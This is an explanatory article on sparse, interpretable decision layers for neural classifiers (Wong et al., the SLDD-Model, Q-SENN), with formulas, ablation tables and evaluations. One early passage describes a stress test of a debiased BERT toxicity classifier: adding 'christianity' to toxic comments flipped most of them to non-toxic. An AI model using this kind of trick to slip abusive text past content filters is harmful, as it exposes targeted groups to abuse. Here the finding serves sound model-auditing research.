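The method's most convincing use was on two versions of BERT that detect toxic comments. Researchers had found that the first, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, but they had needed comments labelled by the group mentioned to show this. The second, Debiased-BERT, had been given training meant to remove the bias.

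Wong and colleagues fitted sparse layers to both models. They used LIME to estimate which 30 words activated each feature most strongly on average, and made a word cloud from those words. In the sparse Toxic-BERT, words referring to identity groups made up 27 per cent of the clouds for features that counted towards toxicity. The problem was harder to see in the dense layer, where such words made up only 7.5 per cent of the clouds even for the ten largest features.

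In Debiased-BERT, identity words had largely disappeared from the evidence for toxicity, but they made up 43 per cent of the word clouds for features that counted as evidence against it. This suggested that mentioning a religion would make an insult look harmless to the model. To test this, Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the sparse model had classified correctly. The label changed to non-toxic in 74.4 per cent of cases.

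They then gave the same sentences to the original Debiased-BERT with its dense layer, and it classified 62.2 per cent of them as non-toxic. This confirmed the hypothesis suggested by the sparse layer on the unaltered model, as any claim about the original network requires. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the original scores in the printed examples were 0.51 or 0.52, barely above the threshold of 0.5, so a small change in score was enough to change the label. The study also gives no rate for a neutral word added in the same place, so it is unclear how many of the changes came from the meaning of "christianity" and how many from adding any extra word.

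### Counterfactuals and mistakes

Wong and colleagues also used the word clouds to construct counterfactuals, small changes to an input that reverse the decision. In a positive film review, they replaced a word that activated a feature with one that pushed the same feature in the opposite direction. Changing "something likable about the marquis" to "something irritating about the marquis" lowered the score for positive sentiment from 0.73 to 0.34. Such swaps reversed the sparse model's decision in 73.1 per cent of cases and the dense model's in 52.2 per cent. Replacing praise with criticism would lower the score in any competent classifier, so the meaningful result is the difference between the two rates.

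For images, people had to supply the descriptions. Workers saw photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, and said whether the photographs shared a pattern and whether that pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. They identified a pattern in 20 per cent more cases when the feature came from the sparse layer. One feature for "ballplayer" responded to chain-link fences, and one for "snorkel" to water. When the researchers pasted a fence or water into photographs of other things, the sparse model's prediction changed to "ballplayer" or "snorkel", and in some cases the dense model's did too. The researchers present these edits as examples and give no success rate.

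With a sparse layer it is also possible to look for the feature behind a mistake. For each misclassified photograph, Wong and colleagues calculated how much more every feature added to the logit of the wrong class than to that of the right one. They then set the feature with the largest difference to zero. In the network from the human study, this single change produced the correct label for 5,673 photographs, or 26 per cent of all its mistakes. (The main text of the paper puts the share on ImageNet at over 30 per cent.)

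To test whether these features had responded to something visible, the researchers showed workers 1,330 of the photographs with visualisations of two features but no labels. The workers judged that the feature behind the mistake matched the photograph in 70.70 per cent of cases, compared with 16.63 per cent for a randomly chosen feature. In 60.12 per cent of cases, they considered it a better match than the top feature of the correct class. Many of the mistakes therefore had a cause that a person could see. In one, red tips on an object had led the model to answer "maracas", and the researchers suggest adding pictures of maracas without red tips to the training data.

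The model confused two classes more often when they shared more features in the sparse layer. For example, it mistook piers for suspension bridges, or the reverse, in 16 to 24 per cent of cases. A designer can look up which features the two classes share.

These diagnoses do not explain the backbone. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) makes a whole language network sparse, not only its last layer, so that researchers can trace a computation through it. Tracing a computation takes far more work than reading a decision layer. The researchers interpreted circuits for three tasks, chosen because they seemed simple, and each circuit took about a day.

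## The SLDD-Model: training features to fit a layer with five inputs per class

Wong and colleagues left the backbone unchanged, so their sparse layer had to work with features learned for a dense one. In 2022, Norrenbrock and colleagues presented the SLDD-Model (short for "sparse low-dimensional decision") at a workshop. They also fitted a sparse layer to a trained network, but then trained the backbone further so that its features would adapt to the few remaining weights.

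Norrenbrock and colleagues first train a dense network with an extra loss term that encourages its features to respond to different parts of the image. They then select 50 of its 2,048 features, fit a sparse layer to those 50 with glm-saga, and fine-tune the backbone while the layer stays fixed. None of these steps requires labels for attributes such as "red wing".

### The feature diversity loss

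A class with only five features can't afford duplicates, such as two that both respond to the crest. While training the dense network, Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore add a diversity loss to the usual classification loss:

*L = L_class + βL_div*

Here β sets how much diversity counts. The diversity loss works on the feature maps, which are 14-by-14 grids in this case because the photographs measure 448 by 448 pixels. For each feature *l* and each position *p* in the grid, it uses the value

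*s_l(p) = softmax(M_l)(p) × (f_l / max f) × (|w_l| / ‖w‖₂)*

where *M_l* is the feature map, *f_l* the activation, and *w_l* the feature's weight for the predicted class. At every position only the largest value among all the features counts, and the loss is minus the sum of these largest values:

*L_div = −Σ_p max_l s_l(p)*

Suppose an image has only two positions, and two equally important features each have 0.9 of their response in one position and 0.1 in the other. If both features peak at the same position, the largest values at the two positions are 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1.0. If they peak at different positions, both largest values are 0.9, so the sum is 1.8 and the loss is lower.

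The softmax turns each map into positive shares that add up to one, so the loss compares where features respond. The activation ratio, *f_l* / max *f*, reduces the influence of features that are barely present. Without it, the loss would push a crest feature to respond to a patch of background in a photograph of a bird with no crest. The weight ratio, |*w_l*| / ‖*w*‖₂, reduces the influence of features that have little weight for the predicted class. The loss therefore allows two features to respond to the same place if they never describe the same bird.

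Norrenbrock and colleagues tested the loss without each of these ratios. With the full loss, the finished model classified 84.0 per cent of the birds correctly. Without the activation ratio, the features were about as diverse, but accuracy fell to 83.4 per cent, the same as with no diversity loss. Without the weight ratio, the best β they found was so small that the loss had almost no effect on diversity, and accuracy was 83.1 per cent. Spreading features out seems to improve accuracy only when they are present in the image and used together.

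The loss uses location as a proxy for meaning, which is not always accurate. It discourages a class from using separate features for the colour and the shape of a bill, because both are found in the same place. Yet this loss does not penalise two features that both respond to red feathers if one responds on the belly and the other on the back.

Norrenbrock and colleagues measure diversity using the five features with the largest weights for the predicted class. They take the largest of the features' softmax values at each position, add these up and divide by five. This measure, diversity@5, runs from 20 to 100 per cent. The loss raised it from 46.5 to 72.6 per cent in the finished model, which is unsurprising because the loss and the measure have nearly the same formula. The measure also depends on the scale of the maps. PIP-Net scores 20.5 per cent, close to the minimum, although its features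 respond to very small regions. *QPM* corrects for this by first dividing each map by its average size. On the corrected measure PIP-Net scores 99 per cent, the SLDD-Model 88 and an ordinary ResNet-50 58, so the improvement is not only an effect of scale. *DINO-QPM* (2026), a later model built on a frozen backbone, still uses the loss.

### Adding one feature at a time

Ordinary glm-saga removes individual weights, so hundreds of features can remain, each with a weight for at least one class. To choose 50 features, Norrenbrock and colleagues use its group version, which treats all the weights of one feature as a unit. In the bird dataset, each feature has a column of 200 weights, one for each species. The length of the column (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) indicates how important the feature is overall.

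After each gradient step, the group version shortens every column by a fixed amount, or sets the whole column to zero if it is shorter than that amount, so a feature is kept or removed for all classes together. If the amount is 0.2, a column of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.3, which reduces each of its weights by 40 per cent, while a column of length 0.1 becomes zero.

Norrenbrock and colleagues add a restriction so that exactly one feature enters at a time. The penalty gradually falls, as on an ordinary regularisation path. At each step, only the features already selected and the unselected feature whose weight column has the largest norm may keep their weights. As soon as a new feature has non-zero weights, it joins the selection and the solver restarts. This repeats until 50 features are selected.

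Because the solver fits the new feature together with the selected ones, a near duplicate of a selected feature adds little. But the procedure never removes a feature, even if later choices make it redundant. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues call the resulting selection suboptimal and choose all the features jointly instead.

### Fitting the layer and fine-tuning the backbone

glm-saga then computes a regularisation path for the 50 chosen features. From this path, Norrenbrock and colleagues take the layer with at most ten weights per class on average. They delete its smallest weights until the average is five, because they found that keeping these weights did not improve accuracy after fine-tuning.

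Five is an average, so some classes have more features and others fewer. On ImageNet, the SLDD-Model describes some classes by just two features, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight. Norrenbrock and colleagues later found 14 pairs of classes whose weights were almost exactly proportional to each other. A reader who compared the features of two such classes would see hardly any difference, because the model separates them by the overall size of the weights and by the bias.

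Fine-tuning then changes only the backbone, over 40 passes through the training images. For a photograph of a cardinal, it raises the features with positive weights for "cardinal" and lowers those that support high-scoring wrong classes. If the cardinal and the summer tanager have equal weights on a "red belly" feature, a stronger response raises both logits equally, so other features have to separate the two species. A feature with weights for 20 species is corrected using photographs of all 20, which favours a property the species share.

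Norrenbrock and colleagues select existing features instead of mixing them into new ones, partly to preserve what the features originally meant. Fine-tuning weakens this advantage, because a feature that responded to crests in the dense network may respond to something else afterwards. Anyone who wants to name the features therefore has to examine the fine-tuned model.

### What each step contributes

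The table gives the percentage of CUB-2011 test photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly after each step, averaged over five runs. The sparse layers have five weights per class.

| Model | Without diversity loss | With diversity loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2,048 features | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Sparse, any of 2,048 features | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 85.3 | 86.5 |
| Sparse, 50 features | 79.5 | 81.7 |
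| The same, fine-tuned | 83.4 | 84.0 |

With 50 features, the diversity loss adds 2.2 points of accuracy before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards. Fine-tuning adds 3.9 points without the loss and 2.3 with it, so the two steps evidently solve some of the same problem. The loss makes a larger difference to the finished model on FGVC-Aircraft, a set of photographs of 100 aircraft types, where it raises accuracy from 88.1 to 90.1 per cent.

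Most of the remaining loss in accuracy comes from limiting the total number of features. A fine-tuned layer that can choose among all 2,048 features is only 0.1 points less accurate than the dense one, and limiting it to 50 lowers accuracy by another 2.5 points. The gap was smaller when Norrenbrock and colleagues trained both models on more heavily varied images for *Q-SENN*, with the SLDD-Model reaching 85.7 per cent and the dense network 86.7.

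On ImageNet, the sparse layer needs fine-tuning to come close to the dense network's accuracy. With 50 features of the pretrained network, it classified 44.8 per cent of the photographs correctly before fine-tuning and 72.8 per cent after, compared with 76.1 per cent for the dense network. With all 2,048 features available, the fine-tuned model reached 76.7 per cent, slightly more than the dense network. The dense network did not receive the extra training, so this result is not evidence that sparsity improves accuracy.

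Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy. With DenseNet121, another common backbone, on a dataset of 555 kinds of bird, it lowered average accuracy from 72.8 to 64.6 per cent when the layer could use any feature, and results varied greatly between runs. When the layer could use only 50 features, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 71.0 to 80.5 per cent. Norrenbrock and colleagues see this as a benefit of sharing features between classes.

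They also varied the number of weights per class and found that accuracy changed little until the number fell below five. For these datasets, this result is a better reason to choose five than Miller's article on memory.

### Why sparsity alone is not enough

The SLDD-Model uses at most 50 features to prevent class detectors, which are features that each respond to a single class. If the backbone supplied one for each of the 200 species, every class would need only one weight, and the layer would be as sparse as possible but would not explain the model's decisions. The limit reduces accuracy, and five weights per class would keep each explanation short even without it.

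Something close to this happens in a widely used network, ResNet-50. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of ResNet-50 weights pretrained on ImageNet, V1 and V2. For *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock and colleagues fitted sparse layers to both. The layer on V1 reached 58 per cent accuracy with 4.7 features per class, and the layer on V2 reached 66 per cent with only 1.1. The layer on V2 needs so few features only because many of them already recognise a class, so Norrenbrock and colleagues use V1.

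To detect this problem they introduced a measure called dependence, γ. For each image, it takes the products of weight and activation for the predicted class, ignores their signs, and divides the largest by the sum of them all:

*γ = average over images of (max_l |w_l f_l| / Σ_l |w_l f_l|)*

In the cardinal example from the first section, the largest product is 1.80 and the sum of the products' absolute values is 5.28, so the dependence for that photograph is 34 per cent. In the original dense layers, the average dependence is 3 per cent for V1 and 44 per cent for V2, which means that a single feature out of 2,048 supplies on average nearly half of V2's sum.

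Dependence is an imperfect measure of whether a layer has class detectors. It cannot fall below 20 per cent in a class with five features, so a sparse layer will usually score higher than a dense one even if it has no class detectors. A feature that many classes share can also produce a high value if its weight for one class is large. But several detectors for the same class would split the total, which would keep the value down.

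*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) shows that class detectors can also arise in a model designed to be interpretable. Its features, called prototypes, each respond to a type of image patch. The decision layer has no negative weights, so every prototype found in the image adds to the score of one or more classes. The designer sets only an upper limit on the number of prototypes, and training favours using few. Classes can share prototypes but do not have to. With 731 prototypes for the birds and about 12 per species, the average prototype counted towards only about three species.

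In *QPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues calculated how much of each feature's total activation came from the class that activated it most. For PIP-Net, this share averaged 24 per cent on the birds and 37 per cent on the cars, and reached 99 per cent for some features. For the SLDD-Model, it averaged about 4 per cent on both datasets. A low share does not prove that a feature represents a clear concept, since the features of an ordinary ResNet-50 average about 2 per cent.

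When there are fewer features than classes, not every class can have its own detector. With 50 features and 200 species, at least 150 species have none. But limiting the number of features hardly affects dependence. On the birds, dependence is 46.9 per cent for the SLDD-Model and 49.2 per cent for a sparse layer fitted to an ordinary ResNet-50 with no limit on the total number of features. Since the weights can take any value, a class can still depend mainly on one feature, with a large weight on that feature and small weights on the other four.

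The limit may also encourage polysemantic features, which are not class detectors but are still hard to interpret because no single name fits everything they respond to. Nauta and colleagues illustrate this with cartoon pictures in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A person would expect one feature for the sun and one for the dog, but a network trained to use few features could learn a single one for "sun or dog" and classify the pictures perfectly. Similarly, a feature shared by 20 bird species could respond to several groups of species that have nothing visible in common.

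### Matching features to bird attributes

Fifty features are few enough for a person to examine one by one, and the attribute labels of CUB-2011 help. For each feature and attribute, Norrenbrock and colleagues calculate

*C = (average activation with the attribute − average without it) / (highest activation − lowest activation)*

An attribute counts as present if the annotator marked it as "probably" or "definitely" present, and annotations marked as guesses are excluded. The paper shows the matches with a score above 20 per cent for one example model. Some of the model's features correspond to colours and one to a needle-shaped bill, while others match no attribute. The needle-bill feature has a non-zero weight for all four species that show such a bill in more than 30 per cent of their photographs.

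This is reasonable evidence that the feature is related to those birds, but weaker evidence that it is related to their bills. Hummingbirds have needle-like bills, but they are also tiny and often photographed in mid-air, and a difference between averages cannot separate properties that occur together. Norrenbrock and colleagues also blurred patches of each image and recorded how far the activation fell, which shows where the feature responds. If blurring the bill lowers the activation most, the bill becomes a more convincing explanation than the bird's size, though this doesn't show whether the bill's shape or colour matters.

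*Q-SENN* turns the comparison into a single score for each model. The score is the largest difference that any attribute makes to a feature, divided by the feature's average activation above its minimum, then averaged over the features. On the birds, the SLDD-Model scores 1.9, compared with 1.0 for the dense network and 3.0 for a concept bottleneck model, which learns from attribute labels.

The ranking is plausible, but a feature that detects only a single class can also score highly. For example, a feature might be 1 for one of 200 equally common species and 0 for the others, so its average is 0.005. If that species and nine others share an attribute, the feature's average is 0.1 with the attribute and 0 without it, which gives a score of 20. A high score is therefore meaningful only if the feature is also shown to respond to more than one class.

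Without attribute labels, someone has to look at the images and form a hypothesis about what a feature detects. In a model trained on FGVC-Aircraft, Norrenbrock and colleagues noticed a feature whose activations fell into two groups, high and low, and the images suggested that it responded to aircraft with four engines. They then checked two four-engined types, the Airbus A340-500 and the BAe 146-300, and found that the photographs with the lowest activations did not show all four engines clearly. This supports the hypothesis, but they note that the feature might also respond to propellers. Both types are jets, so the check could not rule that out.

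## Q-SENN: reducing the weights to plus, minus and zero

In the SLDD-Model, a weight can take any value. If "red belly" has a weight of 0.9 for the cardinal and 0.3 for the summer tanager, the network can tell the two birds apart by how red the belly is. Q-SENN, which Norrenbrock and colleagues published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2024, removes these gradations by giving every non-zero weight the same size. In their example, "four-legged" would count towards the class "dog", most features, such as colour, would be neutral, and "feline" might count against it if the dataset also contained several kinds of cat.

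Q-SENN starts like the SLDD-Model, by training a dense network with the diversity loss and then selecting 50 of its features. Unlike the SLDD-Model, it rounds the weights of the sparse layer and repeats the fitting and fine-tuning several times.

### The rounding rule

The rule starts from a regularisation path computed by glm-saga. For the SLDD-Model, Norrenbrock and colleagues take an already sparse layer from this path. For Q-SENN, they take the layer with the weakest penalty, which has many more non-zero weights. Most of these weights are tiny, which they regard as a sign of overfitting to the training images. They expect only the large weights to generalise to new images, and a weak penalty leaves more large weights to choose from.

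The designer decides how many weights to keep in the whole table. This number, *n_w*, is usually five times the number of classes, so 1,000 for the 200 bird species. The threshold ε is the size of the smallest weight that survives:

*ε = the n_w-th largest value of |w| in the table*

The average size of the surviving weights is

*α = (sum of |w| over all weights with |w| ≥ ε) / n_w*

and each weight *w* then becomes

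*+α if w ≥ ε, −α if w ≤ −ε, and 0 otherwise.*

This invented example has two classes and three features, and the designer keeps three weights. The three largest sizes are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, so the threshold is 0.40 and the average is 1.90 / 3 = 0.633. The last column gives the logits, without biases, for an image whose features are 2, 1 and 0.5.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
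| Class A before | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 1.65 |
| Class B before | 0.02 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Class A after | +0.633 | 0 | −0.633 | 0.95 |
| Class B after | 0 | +0.633 | 0 | 0.63 |

Class A still wins, but its lead shrinks from 1.06 to 0.32. On a different image, rounding can change the answer. With features of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, class A leads 0.75 to 0.51 before rounding, but class B leads 0.57 to 0.32 afterwards. The backbone therefore has to adapt to the rounded layer through fine-tuning.

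Since α is the same everywhere, a reader can ignore it and treat the weights as +1, −1 and 0. The threshold is also the same everywhere, with the drawback that classes can keep different numbers of features. Class A keeps two and class B only one, because the rule fixes how many weights are kept in the whole table but not in each row. Each class also keeps its own bias.

### Why equal weights favour on-or-off features

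Two species that share a feature with the same sign now always have the same weight on it, so a stronger response cannot help to separate them. For example, the exact shade of red on the belly no longer helps to tell a cardinal from a tanager. The feature can only separate the species that have it from those that do not, so training rewards a high value for the first group and a low value for the second, and values in between are of little use.

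Class detectors are less useful in Q-SENN for the same reason. In the SLDD-Model, a feature that mainly recognises cardinals can have a large weight for the cardinal and small weights for the other species it supports. In Q-SENN it would support all of these species equally, and other features would have to compensate.

Norrenbrock and colleagues test whether features behave as on-or-off switches using mean shift, a clustering method that determines the number of groups from the data. They apply it to each feature's values on the training images and count the feature as binary if mean shift finds exactly two groups. In a dense ResNet-50 trained on the birds, 15 per cent of features are binary by this test, compared with 67 per cent in a concept bottleneck model, which learns from yes-or-no attribute labels.

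A feature that is on for cardinals and off for everything else also has two groups, so having two groups does not rule out a class detector. The researchers therefore checked whether the "on" group contained more images than the largest class in the training data. In the dense network, only one binary feature across five training runs passed this check. All of Q-SENN's binary features passed, so none of them recognises only one species, though they could still be polysemantic.

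### Fitting and fine-tuning four times

The first sparse layer has to use the dense network's features, and some of its assignments rest on coincidences. If a feature responds partly to branches, and the cardinals in the training photographs often sit on branches, glm-saga may assign that feature to the cardinal. During fine-tuning, the feature must also help identify all the other species it is assigned to, some of which appear on water or in the air. It becomes more general, its link to the cardinal stops being useful, and the next fit can drop that link.

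This is why Norrenbrock and colleagues repeat the cycle. They fit and round a layer, fine-tune the backbone for 10 passes through the training images, and then fit a new layer to the changed features. The fourth and last round takes 40 passes. The 50 features stay the same throughout, but their assignments to classes can change. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the backbone's weights, falls by 10 per cent from one round to the next to help the assignments settle.

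To check whether the assignments settle, the researchers ran eight rounds and counted the new assignments in each. The share of new assignments fell continuously, and most of the change had happened by the fourth round, so they chose to use four rounds to save computing time. This shows that the procedure converges on a stable set of assignments, but not that the discarded ones were the coincidences.

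### What rounding and repetition contribute

The paper reports Q-SENN without rounding and without repetition. The SLDD-Model has neither, so it can serve as a fourth case, although its layer comes from a different point on the regularisation path. These are the results for ResNet-50 on CUB-2011:

| | Neither (SLDD-Model) | Rounding only | Repetition only | Both (Q-SENN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 85.7 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
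| Diversity@5 (%) | 67.2 | 70.9 | 64.4 | 78.1 |
| Binary features (%) | 78.0 | 90.4 | 53.2 | 80.4 |
| Alignment with attributes | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The four models' accuracies are too close to rank, since Q-SENN's result varies by about 0.4 points between runs. Rounding 1,000 different weights to a single size evidently does not reduce accuracy on this dataset. On ImageNet, Q-SENN reached 74.3 per cent and the SLDD-Model 72.7, but the researchers did not test the two changes separately there.

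Rounding raises the diversity of a class's features from 64.4 to 78.1 per cent when the fitting is repeated, and by less when it is not. It also reduces the dependence on a single feature. The largest product of weight and activation falls from 47 to about 30 per cent of the total for the predicted class. Part of this drop follows directly from the rounding rule, because a feature can now dominate only through its activation.

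Repetition alone lowers the share of binary features from 78.0 per cent in the SLDD-Model, which has no rounding, to 53.2 per cent. Adding rounding raises it to 80.4 per cent in Q-SENN, roughly restoring the original share. Q-SENN's share also varies by almost nine points between runs, so its lead over the SLDD-Model on this dataset is little evidence of a real difference.

Other backbones provide better evidence. With DenseNet121, the share on the birds rises from 7.6 per cent in the SLDD-Model to 51.6 in Q-SENN, and with Inception-v3, another common network, it rises from 40.8 to 53.2. On photographs of aircraft with ResNet-50, the share falls slightly, from 74.0 to 71.2. Equal weights seem to push features towards on-or-off behaviour, but how strongly depends on the network and the data.

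The main drawback, shown in the last row, is that rounding reduces alignment with human attributes. Repetition raises the alignment score from 1.9 to 3.1, but adding rounding lowers it to 2.2. By this measure, someone who mainly wants features that match familiar attributes would do better to leave the weights unrounded.

But this measure also gives high scores to features that are rarely active, such as class detectors. The score of 3.1 is suspiciously good, slightly above the concept bottleneck model's 3.0. Some of the drop could therefore come from features being active more often rather than from a weaker match with what people see.

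Repetition also lengthens training. On one graphics card, the steps after dense training took 211 minutes for Q-SENN on the birds and 100 for the SLDD-Model. Most of the difference disappears if glm-saga computes a shorter path and stops earlier. Q-SENN then needs 131 minutes and loses only 0.2 points of accuracy, whereas the SLDD-Model loses 2.1 points with the same shortcut. A rough fit affects Q-SENN less because the method discards the exact weights and later rounds can correct mistakes. On ImageNet, the shortcut reduces an estimated 300 hours to about 107, close to the 110 hours the SLDD-Model needs at full precision. Classifying an image takes no longer than before.

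However, when Norrenbrock and colleagues retrained Q-SENN to compare it with CHiQPM, training did not always converge with Swin-Transformer-Small, a backbone with a different architecture. They suspected that Q-SENN's settings needed adjusting and reported no result for this combination.

### More than one size of weight

A compromise is to allow a few sizes of weight, such as "strong" and "weak". Norrenbrock and colleagues tested this by dividing the range above the threshold into equal intervals and replacing each weight with the average of its interval. With two intervals, every weight is strongly or weakly positive, strongly or weakly negative, or zero.

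The additional sizes generally did not improve accuracy, and helped slightly only on TravelingBirds. Diversity fell sharply, and with three sizes it was already close to that of the SLDD-Model. This fits the explanation for on-or-off features, since the model can again use how strongly a feature responds to tell apart two species with different weights on it. It also suggests that the benefit comes from making the weights equal, and that modestly reducing the number of possible values achieves little.

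### Birds in front of misleading backgrounds

TravelingBirds, which Norrenbrock and colleagues describe in *QPM*, is a version of CUB-2011 that tests whether a classifier has learned to recognise the bird or its surroundings. In the training images, a photograph of a scene replaces the background, and each species always has the same kind of scene. All the cardinals might appear in front of a bamboo forest, for example. In the test images the scenes are random, so a network that has learned to identify cardinals by the bamboo will do very well in training and badly in the test.

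| Model (ResNet-50) | CUB-2011 (%) | TravelingBirds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 86.7 | 39.4 |
| Sparse layer on the finished dense network | 77.7 | 36.0 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 82.2 | 36.9 |
| SLDD-Model | 85.7 | 64.1 |
| Q-SENN | 85.9 | 67.3 |
| Q-SENN without rounding | 85.4 | 70.0 |
| Q-SENN without repetition | 85.9 | 63.9 |

Q-SENN keeps 78 per cent of its accuracy, while the dense network keeps less than half. The large improvement comes when the backbone adapts to a sparse layer. If the backbone stays frozen, as in the method of Wong and colleagues, the features still respond to the scenes, and the result is even worse than that of the dense network. Attribute labels, as used in the concept bottleneck model, do not help either.

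Repetition then adds 3.4 points with rounding and 5.9 without it, which is the best evidence for the idea that later fits drop assignments based on coincidence. Rounding subtracts 2.7 points. This may be because an unrounded layer can give a doubtful feature a small weight, while a rounded one has to give it full weight or none.

On ordinary datasets, Q-SENN becomes more accurate with more features in total and, to a lesser degree, with more features per class. On TravelingBirds, however, Norrenbrock and colleagues found that tighter limits, especially on the number of features per class, raised accuracy. They attribute this to the model lacking the capacity to learn all the misleading connections, which forces it to concentrate on more general features. A feature for a red belly can help identify twenty species, but the backgrounds those species appear against may have nothing in common,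 so a single feature for the backgrounds would have to capture each one separately.

The limit on the total number of features probably matters less than the limit on the number per class. In another comparison, the researchers cropped the images to the bird, which removes much of the background. Q-SENN reached 76.7 per cent with 50 features and 78.4 with 202, both with five per class. PIP-Net had 825 features, but fewer than six per class, and still reached 70.1 per cent. Using few features for each decision seems to protect a model even if it has many in total.

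The result also depends heavily on the backbone. With DenseNet121, Q-SENN reached 59.6 per cent and the dense network 45.1. With Inception-v3, the figures were 50.5 and 47.9, and the SLDD-Model did slightly better than Q-SENN. The advantage with ResNet-50 recurred in *QPM*, where Norrenbrock and colleagues trained both models again on smaller images and obtained 67.0 per cent for Q-SENN and 33.8 for the dense network.

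### Naming the features with CLIP

Few datasets have attribute labels like those of CUB-2011 to help name the features. For the others, Norrenbrock and colleagues propose using CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with their captions. CLIP turns each image and each sentence into a list of numbers, and the two lists are similar if the sentence fits the image.

The user first supplies a list of possible names. Norrenbrock and colleagues turn each of them into a simple sentence, such as "This is a photo of a red wing of a bird". CLIP then rates how well each sentence *p* fits each training image *i*, which gives a similarity *S(i, p)*. Next, they standardise the activations of each feature *j* by subtracting the feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

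*v(i, j) = (f_j(i) − mean of f_j) / standard deviation of f_j*

The score of a name for a feature is the sum over all images of one number times the other:

*A(j, p) = Σ_i v(i, j) × S(i, p)*

Suppose there are three images, and a feature has activations of 3, 2 and 1. The standardised values are about 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the similarities to "red wing" are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, the score is 0.12. If the similarities to "blue wing" are 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26, the score is −0.02. "Red wing" is therefore the better name for the feature.

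Because the standardised values add up to zero, a sentence that fits every photograph equally well, such as "This is a photo of a bird", scores zero and would never win. But a sentence whose similarity varies a lot between images has an advantage over one whose similarity varies little, even if both rise and fall with the feature equally reliably. The difference in variation may only mean that CLIP reacts more strongly to some attributes than to others.

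The researchers tested the method on the birds, which have human labels. For each feature, they ranked all 312 attributes by the difference in the feature's average activation between images with and without the attribute. CLIP's first choice had an average rank of 43.1, compared with 156.5 for a random choice and 122.9 for the best fixed list, which proposes the same attributes for every feature. CLIP's first choice is therefore much better than chance, but not yet reliable as a name for the feature.

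CLIP does better at choosing among related attributes. Once it has chosen a type, such as wing colour, its preferred value has an average rank of 2.7 within that type, compared with 7.3 for a random choice. On a scale from 0 per cent for last place to 100 per cent for first, this is 86.2 per cent, about the same as ranking third among 15 colours. This score takes the type as given, so it does not show whether the feature is related to wing colour at all.

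The score also indicates how far to trust a name. When the researchers divided the features into four equal groups by their highest score, the groups with higher scores agreed better with the human labels. In the top three groups, the median rank within the type was first. The features in the lowest group may respond to something that the annotators of CUB-2011 never labelled. A user could accept names with a high score and inspect the other features by hand.

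Even full agreement would not establish what a feature responds to, because CLIP compares the sentence with the whole photograph, not the region where the feature responds. Like the attribute labels, this comparison cannot easily show whether a feature responds to a hummingbird's bill or to the bird's size.

CLIP may also be unreliable on fine distinctions. For *QPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues used a larger version of CLIP to compare the names of ImageNet classes. The similarity score was higher for "hog" and "tank" than for "Rottweiler" and "Doberman", two dog breeds that look much alike. The test compared text with text, so it is only indirect evidence about how well CLIP matches text with images. Still, a method for naming features needs specialised knowledge of this kind of distinction.

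Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, raise a more basic objection to judging features by their agreement with language. If a feature responds to black in some species and brown in others, a language-based method may label it "dark" and rate it perfectly coherent, because the two words are close in meaning. In the network, black and brown may still be separate patterns that happen to share a feature. Conversely, Norrenbrock and colleagues point out in *CHiQPM* that a feature may detect a single, consistent pattern for which people have no word, so no list of names would contain the right one. They suggest coining words for such patterns and teaching them to people.

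### Why classes remain hard to compare

Readers of a global explanation often want to know how the model distinguishes two similar classes. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that Q-SENN's explanations show this poorly because the model uses negative weights, biases and unequal numbers of features.

Negative weights are hard to interpret because they can turn the absence of a feature into evidence for a class. After normalisation, a feature that is absent from the image has a value below zero, and multiplying that value by a negative weight gives a positive contribution. Suppose "white wing bar" has a weight of −1 for the cardinal and a value of −0.5 on a photograph without a wing bar. This adds 0.5 to the cardinal's score, and a photograph of an empty branch would add the same amount. A feature map cannot illustrate this evidence, since there is no place in the image to highlight.

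Classes have unequal numbers of features because a single threshold applies to the whole table. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that the number varied widely between species in all five models they trained. Features belonging to classes with few features also tended to be less general, as one would expect, because the model must recognise a class with only one or two features almost entirely from those.

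The biases make the comparison even harder. A class with eight positive features can reach a higher score than a class with two, and a larger bias for the second class can make up for the difference. Suppose the cardinal has "red belly, crest, black face, thick bill, no white wing bar" and the tanager has only "red belly, thick bill" but a higher bias. The reader can see that the crest favours the cardinal, but not how much of that advantage the tanager's higher bias cancels out.

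Some evidence suggests that Q-SENN's descriptions poorly reflect real similarities between classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues took the 25 pairs of bird species most alike in their human attribute labels and measured how similar each pair's rows of weights were, relative to the similarity of the birds. On this measure, which they call structural grounding, Q-SENN scored 23.4 per cent, below the SLDD-Model (29.2), the dense network (34.0) and QPM (47.9), whose weights are only ones and zeros. Q-SENN therefore often gives quite different descriptions of two birds that look nearly the same. These descriptions can still work for classification, but they don't single out the one detail that differs.

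On ImageNet, Q-SENN has the opposite problem. The researchers found nine pairs of classes whose rows were more than 99 per cent similar. Two different rows of ternary weights over 50 features can never be that similar, so the classes in each pair must have exactly the same weights. Only their biases differ, and a bias is the same for every image. The class with the higher bias therefore always scores higher, and the model can never predict the other. The SLDD-Model can still separate its near-identical pairs by the sizes of their weights.

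Negative weights may still be useful for some data. Norrenbrock and colleagues imagine a set of birds in which every species but one has a black beak. The shortest description of the exception is "no black beak", but a model without negative weights might have to assign "black beak" to all the other species. The datasets they tested do not seem to require negative weights. QPM, which has none, reached 85.1 per cent on the bird images, compared with 84.7 for Q-SENN on the same images, and was only 0.1 points behind Q-SENN on ImageNet.

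## QPM: choosing binary class descriptions by discrete optimisation

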